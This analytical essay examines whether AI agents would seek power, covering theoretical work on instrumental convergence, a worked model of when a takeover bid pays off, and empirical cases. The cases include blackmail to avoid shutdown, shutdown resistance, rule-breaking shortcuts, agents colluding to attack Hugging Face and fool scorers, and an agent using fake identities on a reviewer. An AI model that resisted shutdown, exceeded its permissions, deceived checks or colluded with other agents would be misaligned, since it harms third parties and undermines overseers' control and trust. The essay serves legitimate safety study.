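He then compares two options, A and B, using four definitions of "more power".

| Definition | A gives more power than B if | How often a random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | More than half the time |
| Interiority | A offers every lottery that B offers, and lets the agent adjust each of them slightly in any direction | Always (probability 1) |
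| Permuted inclusion | A meets the inclusion test after we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | A meets the interiority test after we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

A ticket valid on buses and trains gives you more power, in the sense of inclusion, than one valid only on buses. But if you don't care about trains, you have no reason to prefer it. Interiority is a more demanding kind of power. Extra money might give an agent this kind of power if it slightly raised the chance of success at anything the agent tried. Every random agent would then want the money, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

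Relabeling makes more options comparable but weakens the result. An agent might have to choose between one lottery that favors tea over coffee and a pair of lotteries that both favor coffee over tea. The pair can count as more powerful under permuted inclusion, but an agent that prefers tea would do better with the single lottery. A random agent is as likely to prefer tea as coffee, so the pair's extra power gives no advantage on average.

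Tarsney's results support survival as an instrumental goal more strongly than Gallow's do. An agent that has shut down can't influence anything, so only one lottery is available to it. An agent that stays on can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has many other options. Survival therefore gives it more power in the sense of inclusion, and usually in the sense of interiority. Tarsney admits that this argument is somewhat idealized. For example, people might trust AI more if an agent shut down when they asked, but not if it ignored the request and then did nothing.

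Tarsney gives a similar argument for information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so its options don't shrink. He extends the argument to cognitive improvements that help an agent learn more from the evidence it already has. On this point his model supports Bostrom's list more than Gallow's model does, although real agents usually have to give something up to improve.

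### Options that nobody can rank

The first two definitions rarely apply to real decisions, because almost every choice means giving something up. You can't rank a career in medicine above a career in law by inclusion, since each makes some things possible that the other doesn't. Tarsney proves that no single score for power both works in every case and predicts what a random agent would probably choose.

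In a version of his proof with ten outcomes, a restaurant picks your dinner at random from ten dishes and offers you one of two cards. The first lets you remove a dish, which leaves each of the other nine with a 1/9 chance. The second lets you make one dish three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a 1/4 chance and the rest 1/12 each.

Someone who likes everything except liver should take the first card, which guarantees a good dinner, because the second card leaves a 1/12 chance of liver. Someone who likes only curry should take the second card, which gives a 1/4 chance of curry instead of 1/9. Neither card gives more power in general. We can't say which card random agents will tend to choose unless we know whether they are mostly easy or mostly hard to please.

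In many situations, therefore, we can't predict anything from instrumental convergence unless we know something about the agent's goals. Tarsney adds that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. If we know nothing about its goals, it seems just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out. But developers can try to train agents to avoid seeking power, and if they succeed, an agent is much more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it.

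### Near-absolute power

These problems mostly disappear when an agent could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer can do better, whatever it wants. With absolute power, the diner who hates liver and the one who wants curry would both get what they like. No agent is likely to get absolute power, but power that comes close is almost as attractive. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximizers, unless they already have very good prospects or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it.

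He contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out some attractive things, such as a quiet private life. The fact that power is a convergent instrumental goal may then be of fairly little use in predicting what AI agents will do.

In the models of Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar, Gallow, and Tarsney, agents can have a reason to keep their options open without ever becoming more intelligent. Removing self-improvement therefore does not weaken the Usefulness premise.

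Without self-improvement, the premise is less informative about an agent's behavior. In the classic argument, an intelligence explosion gives an agent an excellent chance of near-absolute power, and Tarsney's results are most predictive in that case. An agent that doesn't improve itself is more likely to have rivals and supervisors, and to face choices like the one between the two cards. To predict that it will seek power, we have to know more about its goals or show that it could get near-absolute power in some other way, such as by cooperating with many other agents.

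Shutdown is a partial exception, because staying on usually leaves an agent with more options than being off, whether the agent is ordinary or superintelligent. The models therefore give more support to the worry that limited agents would have a reason to avoid shutdown than to the worry that they would have a reason to take over the world.

An agent can want more power without wanting other people to have less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses any. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Such competition is likely if an agent is misaligned, but the models don't show how often it leads to disempowerment. Turner and colleagues likewise say they don't yet understand when agents that seek POWER would tend to disempower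 others.

Tarsney says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. He thinks the most interesting question is how likely such an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and would lose a lot if it failed. His theorems don't answer this, because the answer depends on what the agent stands to lose and how much it wants what power could bring.

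## When an agent of limited ability would seek dangerous power

Thorstad writes that he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he wouldn't sacrifice these for a large sum.

This example shows why Goal Realization, his claim about usefulness, doesn't imply Goal Pursuit, his claim about what agents will do. Money may help an agent achieve some of its goals, but the agent may still not pursue it if that would mean sacrificing its other goals. So we can't get from the first claim to the second without knowing what else the agent cares about.

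Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds a claim about how far agents will go. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he very much hopes to receive his salary every month. Fewer people would seriously harm others to get more money, and very few seek permanent control over humanity. He says this is because people expect to fail and most of them find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. An agent of limited ability would also expect to fail, but whether it would find ruling the world unappealing depends on its goals.

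### How misaligned an agent would have to be

A small error in an agent's values, such as slightly overvaluing green tea, wouldn't lead it to overthrow a government. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent cares far too little about the harm of disempowering people in some ways. In "rapid swamping", the agent may care about that harm, but it values some other goal so much that a feasible amount of success would outweigh the harm in its view.

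The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example that could involve either. Someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad put the same goal to the language model GPT-4o, which listed sensible strategies and refused to consider infecting people. But a model can give the right answer about an imaginary case and behave differently when it carries out a real task.

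Resisting shutdown isn't enough for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Thorstad points out that the agent would also have to believe it must disempower humanity to stay on. An agent could avoid shutdown by copying itself to a rented server, which would leave people in control of the world.

However, the argument can succeed with less than Thorstad asks for. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Dangerous pursuit requires only that some misaligned agents seek power on a dangerous scale. Most people don't want to rule the world, but Bales and colleagues note that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity. If developers release many different agents, at least one could have a disposition to seek such power, even if that disposition is rare.

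### The coherence argument

A defender of the argument might reply that advanced AI would be more single-minded than Thorstad. The usual support for this claim is the coherence argument, which is meant to show that advanced agents will be expected utility maximizers.

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and will pay a penny to trade what it has for something it prefers. After three trades it has an apple again and is three pennies poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump.

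An agent behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it would get otherwise.
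- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance of C is high enough.

The mathematics behind this is undisputed. The coherence argument has two further premises, that somebody could exploit an agent that broke any of the conditions and that advanced agents won't be exploitable.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects that the theorems don't mention exploitation, so the claim about exploitation needs its own argument. He thinks that argument fails for completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if a dollar is added to the egg. They aren't indifferent, because then the dollar would have decided it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

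An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album might choose the album over the egg plus a dollar, then trade the album for the egg alone, and so end up a dollar worse off. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

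A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that critics need a more compelling case against completeness. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also suspects that the money pump for completeness works if we only want to model how an AI behaves. He finds a clearer gap in the case for continuity. An agent that dreads some outcome might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same amount to avoid a 1% or 0.01% risk. The agent avoids a risk each time it pays, so it doesn't face a certain loss, though its choices may look strange.

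Bales also doubts that advanced AI would be immune to every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even when every member is consistent. A money pump does harm only if somebody knows about the inconsistency and can exploit it, and lying is usually an easier way to defraud. An agent that doesn't improve itself relies on its developers to remove its inconsistencies, and they might improve it more by teaching it about the stock market than by removing its last inconsistency.

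Bales's last and most damaging objection is that we can describe *any* behavior as maximizing expected utility. The fruit trader may have wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it got exactly what it wanted. To predict anything, we have to say what kind of thing the agent values. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that values only the state of a simple world at some final time. Such an agent wouldn't value the swaps themselves, so they couldn't make up for the lost pennies. But the theorem assumes that the agent cares about final states, so it doesn't show whether real agents do, which is what we wanted to find out.

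A weaker conclusion still holds. Bales accepts that competition and training will probably push AI toward behaving more like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it meets often. Grace (2021) also argues for a force in that direction in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A push of unknown strength is a reason to expect future agents to make fewer foolish trades, but it doesn't show that they will pursue one goal at everyone else's expense.

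### Drexler's services

Even if advanced agents would be dangerous, people might not need them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which advanced AI consists of many services that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would count as a service even if it knew a great deal about history and engineering.

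Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis against instrumental convergence, since the thesis implies that a very intelligent system could have a goal that gives it no reason to seek power. This implication is correct, but it doesn't show that people will build such systems.

In a later essay, *The Resource Frame*, Drexler traces the fear of AI to our experience of evolved minds, and recommends thinking of AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly says that evolved creatures have drives that persist in every context, whereas the goals of AI systems are narrow and short-sighted. A language model, for example, does nothing unless someone prompts it.

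That is a fair description of a chatbot between questions, but it is less reassuring about an agent in the middle of a long assignment, which already has a task and may need several days to finish it. Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, also claimed that general-purpose agents offer "no compelling value". The number of agents that Anthropic alone now runs counts against this. About four years later, Drexler still thought that the report's abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. He has a point, because people give most of today's agents limited assignments. But a customer who wants an AI to make as much money as possible with hardly any supervision is asking for an agent with an open-ended goal, and a set of separate services would not meet that request.

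Drexler warns that AI services could help people develop dangerous agents. He also says we need to learn more about how to stop agent-like behavior from emerging among the services.

### What Agency requires

Dictators have seized power without satisfying the four conditions. The argument doesn't need a perfect maximizer, only an agent that:

- keeps roughly the same goal for long enough to carry out a plan;
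- cares about results far enough in the future for power to pay off;
- considers plans that involve gaining power.

Bales suggests something similar at the end of his paper: whether an AI fits a mathematical model may matter less than whether it is broadly goal-directed and what its goals are. The goals he singles out as possible causes of power-seeking cover long periods and large areas and are hard to satisfy. An AI that values every chess game it wins, with no limit on when, where or how many, has such a goal.

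So the failure of the coherence argument removes one reason to believe Agency but doesn't refute it. Carlsmith's reasons for believing it are about the usefulness of planning and don't depend on money pumps. Inconsistency also isn't always a safeguard, because although an inconsistent agent might abandon a plan to seize power halfway through, it might also attempt one that a more careful agent would have rejected as hopeless.

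### When a bid for control is worth the risk

The numbers in this example are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Suppose an agent values a successful bid for control at 1 and a failed bid at 0. If it continues to cooperate with people, it gets a value of *c*, somewhere between the two. If its chance of success is *p*, the bid is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*,

so the agent tries only if *p* > *c*.

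| Value of cooperation (*c*) | Chance of success it needs | With a 2% chance | With a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | More than 90% | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 0.3 | More than 30% | Cooperates | Tries |
| 0.001 | More than 0.1% | Tries | Tries |

The first agent is contented because it already gets most of what it could get by taking over, so it would leave people in charge even if it were fairly capable. The third gets almost nothing it wants from cooperation, so limited ability hardly deters it. To deter it, people would have to keep its chance of success below one in a thousand. These results fit Tarsney's conclusion that near-absolute power tempts most agents unless their prospects are already very good, but they also show that a discontented agent may gamble on power it will probably never get.

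An agent can end up in the last row whether its goal is ambitious or modest. It might want to cover a continent with paperclip factories when people will allow it only one factory, or it might only want to finish its research when its operators plan to delete it before it is done.

The result also depends on how bad failure is. If a failed bid were worth −1, as bad as success is good, the third agent would need a chance of success just over 50% for a bid to be worthwhile. Failure might be that bad if people responded by training the agent to work against its old goals.

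The agent can also wait. Suppose the third agent has a 2% chance of success today and expects to have a 10% chance in a year. Waiting is better if it has more than a 20% chance of still running then with the same goals, since 20% of 10% is 2%. An agent that improves itself can raise its own chances in the meantime, but one that doesn't depends on learning more about its surroundings, getting more access from people, or being joined by other agents. People may also strengthen their defenses or replace it with a newer model. It therefore has less reason to wait than the AI in the classic argument, and more reason to make an early attempt that will probably fail. If it does wait, it will behave just like an agent that is content with its situation.

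All of this assumes that the agent judges its chances correctly. An agent that mistakes a 2% chance for a 50% chance will behave as shown in the last column, so limited ability can also make an agent reckless.

### Bounded goals, short horizons and prohibitions

An agent might want to win ten games of chess rather than as many as possible. If it expects to do this by ordinary means 98% of the time, its *c* is 0.98, and a bid for control would be worth trying only if it were almost certain to succeed. The agent might still take some idle computing power to raise 98% to 99%, if it could do so safely, which would be Goal Pursuit but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

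A bounded goal is less of a safeguard when the agent can't achieve it by permitted means. If an agent has to fix a database and lacks the password, its *c* may be close to 0, in which case even a small chance of success is enough to make a forbidden route attractive. The agent still has no reason to take over the world if stealing the password would be enough. The danger is greater if it expects people to keep interfering unless it disables them.

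An agent with short-term goals has less reason to seek power, because gaining power takes time. If an agent values results 10% less for every day of delay, gaining control in 60 days is worth only about 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.002 times as much to it as gaining control today. It would rather finish a modest job today, even if an attempt to gain control were certain to succeed. But companies want agents for long projects, and an agent that disregards anything two months away would be bad at those, so companies have an incentive to build agents with longer-term goals.

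A prohibition works differently, because it concerns what the agent does and not only what it achieves. Thorstad refuses to rob the bank although he would like the money. Suppose an agent objects to harming people, and so counts an attempt to seize control as a loss of 0.2, whether or not it succeeds. It then tries to seize control only if *p* > *c* + 0.2. A moderate objection like this restrains a discontented agent far more than weakness does. The third agent in the table now needs a chance above 20.1% instead of 0.1%, and the first would need more than 110%, which is impossible.

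Thorstad's two kinds of serious misalignment correspond to two ways this protection can fail. In the first, the agent underweights disempowerment, so its objection to harming people is too weak from the start. In the second, the agent may object strongly to harming people, but another goal matters so much more to it that the objection counts for perhaps 0.0001 on a scale where achieving that goal counts for 1.

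Developers might want an agent to treat some prohibitions as absolute. Such an agent could violate continuity, since it might refuse even a tiny risk of the forbidden outcome, whatever the benefit. Bales's discussion suggests that violating continuity needn't make an agent easy to exploit, so the coherence argument gives little reason to expect AI to lose absolute prohibitions as it becomes more capable.

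The wording of the prohibition would matter a great deal, however. Almost every action carries some tiny risk of harm, so an agent forbidden to take any such risk could do almost nothing. A rule against hacking would still let the agent persuade people to give it power. And an agent required to prevent disasters at any cost, rather than just to avoid causing them, might decide that people are too careless to stay in charge.

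### Giving agents something to lose

People can also try to raise *c*. In essays published in 2025, Carlsmith similarly analyzes an AI's incentives for takeover by considering how likely an attempt is to succeed, how much the AI would gain, what inhibitions it has, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. People can therefore reduce the danger by changing an AI's options as well as its motives, for instance by rewarding it for cooperation.

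Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop a legal version of this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and misaligned AIs could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. The two sides could then trade repeatedly, and each would have something to lose from a conflict.

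This should work best for agents in the middle row of the table. If trade raises an agent's *c* from 0.3 to 0.6, it needs twice the chance of success before it will rebel. Agents that don't improve themselves may also depend on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware for a long time, which makes trade more valuable to them. But if an agent wants to cover a continent with factories, getting ten factories instead of one may raise its *c* only from 0.001 to 0.01.

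Payment could even backfire, because property is a form of power. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of success and a *c* of 0.01, so it cooperates. People then pay it enough to raise its *c* to 0.05, but the money also raises its chance of success to 8%. Although the agent is better off, it now has a reason to rebel. People could instead offer things that are hard to turn into power, such as a promise to run a project the agent cares about, but these will suit only some goals.

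Each side also has to trust the other. An agent may doubt that people will keep a promise to something they can retrain or delete, and people can't easily tell whether the agent is contented or waiting for an opportunity. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an AI might change its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining, provided that others can at least partly observe those goals. They think that AIs in very competitive environments might end up with nearly the same goals. An agent that can't modify itself can't do this, but it could let its developers retrain it in return for something it wants. It would give up some of its present goals to secure the rest, which makes sense only if it expects the retrained agent to keep the bargain.

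## What current agents do in tests and incidents

Goal Pursuit predicts what agents will do, so researchers can test it on existing agents. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in situations where staying switched on, gathering resources or breaking a rule would help them reach a goal, and recorded what they did. In July 2026, agents being tested for hacking skills also attacked real organizations. None of these cases depended on an agent improving itself.

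An agent that resists shutdown does what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but perhaps for a different reason. Four explanations are worth considering:

- Lasting goal: the agent has a final goal that extends beyond its present task, and staying on or gaining resources is a means to it.
- Task drive: the agent tries to finish its present task and removes whatever is in the way, but wants nothing beyond that.
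- Imitation: the model has read many stories about AIs that fight for survival, and it behaves like the AIs in those stories.
- Artificial setup: the researchers gave the model conflicting instructions, left it no good option, or made the test so odd that the model treated it as a puzzle.

More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different behavior. An agent with a lasting goal has a reason to resist shutdown even after it finishes its task, while an agent driven only to finish the task does not. If a model is imitating stories, dramatic threats should affect its behavior. If the setup causes the resistance, clearer instructions should reduce it.

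### Blackmail in a fictional company

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of language models working as agents in fictional companies. Thorstad describes the best-known scenario, in which a Claude 4 model had access to emails. The emails indicated that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

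The programmer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic tested 16 models. Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, models could kill an executive by canceling an emergency alert.

These rates are high partly because the researchers left the models few options. Anthropic found harmful behavior when it was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals". An agent in that position has a *c* close to 0 in the earlier example about bids for control, because it gets almost nothing by cooperating. Anthropic called the setup of the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived". The blackmail scenario also reads like fiction, since the inbox contains both a threat and the perfect means of stopping it.

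Models sometimes used blackmail when the only threat they faced was being replaced. A lasting goal explains this better than a drive to finish a task, though replacement would also stop the agent from finishing its work. The models may also have been imitating fiction, in which AIs often refuse to let people replace them.

Anthropic attributes the blackmail to imitation. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* quotes the company's view that the original cause was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", and reports its claim that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that the behavior was one of several problems Anthropic found when it assessed the Claude 4 models during training.

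The improvement shows that training can remove the behavior, but it doesn't show what caused the behavior in the first place. Better training might suppress a lasting goal just as well as a habit of imitating fiction. Newer models may also recognize the test because it is famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail scenario and another about corporate espionage. The models clearly refused to leak files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space while apparently heading toward a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

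Anthropic has since tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. These actions are signs of misalignment but weaker evidence of instrumental convergence, because deceiving people isn't one of Bostrom's five instrumental goals.

### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research asked 13 models to solve a list of math problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later questions. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

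Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3 when the user's message told them to comply with shutdown requests, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the researchers told it to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when they said that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simple explanation: the models were told both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which mattered more. The company's researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

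| What the researchers did | How often Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Gave no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told it in advance to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| Told it that complying took priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model | 100% |
| Gave no priority rule, but asked for shutdown only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

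The researchers used a stricter measure than Palisade's and counted a run as noncompliant even if the model only looked at some files before shutting down. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs of each.

The last version is the most informative about lasting goals. An agent that wanted to keep running for some further purpose would still have wanted to after handing in its answers, but no model tried to. The threat of being wiped, a common plot in stories about AI, also made no difference once the instructions were clear. These results count against both a lasting goal and imitation of such stories. They fit a drive to finish the task, in a setup that confused the models. Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it didn't comply in the first version, and in 89% of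 such runs in the second.

Palisade's researchers also think that the models resisted mainly to finish the task. Google DeepMind's researchers don't claim that their instructions would work everywhere, and they say the results don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. They regard the test as evidence that unclear instructions could lead to accidents, but not as strong evidence that models pursue their own agenda.

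A reader objected in the comments that this is what instrumental convergence means, since a model that predicts shutdown would stop it from achieving its goal will resist unless it gives more weight to obeying. One of the researchers replied that resisting shutdown because of one particular task is different from seeking to preserve oneself in general. The reader answered that a convergent goal is just one that is useful for many particular tasks. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes such behavior to goal-directed activity, tools and awareness of the situation, not to a survival instinct.

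Both sides have a point, and how much they differ depends on how long tasks last. An agent solving ten math problems has no reason to resist shutdown once it finishes, but an agent that keeps a company's servers running never finishes. Its drive to do the task therefore gives it much the same reasons to avoid shutdown as a lasting goal would.

### Rule-breaking in ordinary work

Other researchers have tried to make their tests less dramatic. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks that an AI might do as a remote assistant. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because a team had run short of credits. The agent could reduce its use of the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval.

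Each task came in eight versions, and each model tried every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what the agent had changed on the computer, so the results didn't depend on what the agent claimed to have done. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), a count that reflects two corrections the researchers made by hand. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

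The reported differences between versions imply these rates, each over 210 runs:

| Version | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but success is critical and the stakes are existential | 1.4% |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
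| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

Models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help them, even with permission, so they probably took shortcuts as a means to an end. That end seems to have been finishing the task. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records supported this interpretation, the agent tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits. Telling the models that the stakes were existential didn't make them take shortcuts more often, which is hard to explain if they were imitating dramatic stories.

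Blocking the official route raised the rate about ninefold. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a similar result from chess. Agents playing a much stronger program occasionally cheated by changing the position on the board, especially if researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. The example about the missing database password would lead us to expect this, since an agent with no permitted way to succeed has little to lose by breaking the rules.

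But some agents follow the rules even when their route is blocked. When the official measures left the cloud team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut 13 out of 18 times when the route was blocked. This fell to 4 out of 18 when the researchers reminded them of the policy, and also when the researchers gave them an approved way to report the problem.

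An artificial setup is a weaker explanation for these shortcuts than for the blackmail. The researchers found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 runs, and it took the shortcut in one of those. Models could have suspected a test in other runs without writing it down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also note that their tasks are short, affect no real people and don't reveal a model's goals. They found no direct evidence of coherent plans against users.

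In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and Wei (2026) had models work as system administrators and looked for attempts to avoid termination, gain resources or autonomy, change the environment, or hide what they were doing. After correcting for errors by the AI judge, they estimated rates from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The test detected power-seeking every time they explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates aren't due to an inability to recognize it. However, they found that models resisted changes to their goals more than they sought power. They treat this resistance as a separate problem, but protecting one's goals is on Bostrom's list, so power-seeking rates alone may understate how much convergent behavior there is.

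Some benchmarks assess what models write in response to an imagined situation. For example, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, a 2026 paper on models trained with automatically checkable rewards, uses a prompt that asks an AI to help organize a climate conference. A second model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for signs of goals that nobody requested, such as avoiding shutdown. This method makes it easy to test many models, but a model may describe a plan that it wouldn't carry out, or carry out one that it wouldn't describe. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark by He and colleagues, as a narrow test that mixes what models can do with what they tend to do.

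### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, so many agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents and intended them to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board, mostly about ways to cheat. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,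 and gained access to private records.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, with filters against hacking switched off for the test. The main attack took place on July 11. Many of the agents stopped running at the same time early on July 12, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face had noticed the attack by July 13, when it locked out the remaining agents.

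METR used AI to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the program that would score their work, or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever they could find | 44 |
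| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail, and they warn that the AI they used made mistakes elsewhere. But the pattern fits their wider conclusion that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for a way to deceive it.

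OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and the agents could have passed with answers they worked out within hours of starting the message board. They attacked a company for information they didn't need, so in this case their limited understanding made them more dangerous.

A drive to complete tasks explains most of this behavior, and the agents gathered access and credentials much as instrumental convergence predicts. That drive explains their cooperation less well. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results might help others. Several had little to lose because they thought they had already spoiled their chances, but one gave up a very large remaining budget. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate might have caused this cooperation. The sacrifices are evidence against a strong survival drive, since an agent that wanted above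 all to keep running wouldn't volunteer to end its run.

The attack was mostly technical work, so imitation of science fiction seems unlikely to explain it. The agents may have been influenced more by each other. Of 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. One agent recognized that the attack was outside its assignment and reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

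The artificial setup was partly to blame, since the impossible tasks and the number of agents were part of the test. But Hugging Face is a real company, and METR found no case where an agent decided that attacking it was an intended part of the task. Agents occasionally acted on ethical concerns. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation. No agent told a human what was happening, and only three to six appear to have considered doing so.

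The agents put far more effort into deceiving automated checks than into hiding from people. One agent that had organized much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it learned that the company's systems weren't connected to its task. This doesn't look like a plan for lasting control. However, the investigation covered only events up to July 13, and OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems after that date. The investigation also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

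In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter suggests that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. Both could be right, since Hugging Face's systems were no safer if the agents were using them only to get a test score.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

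Two weeks later, something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations.

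Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often such actions would happen again, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the reviewer whose approval it needed, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against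 a real person without specific instructions to do so.

According to AISI, the agent did all this to solve the challenge. In a post about these runs, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted. AISI had configured some runs incorrectly, so the agent thought it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. This situation resembles the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*. But the configuration errors don't explain all the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

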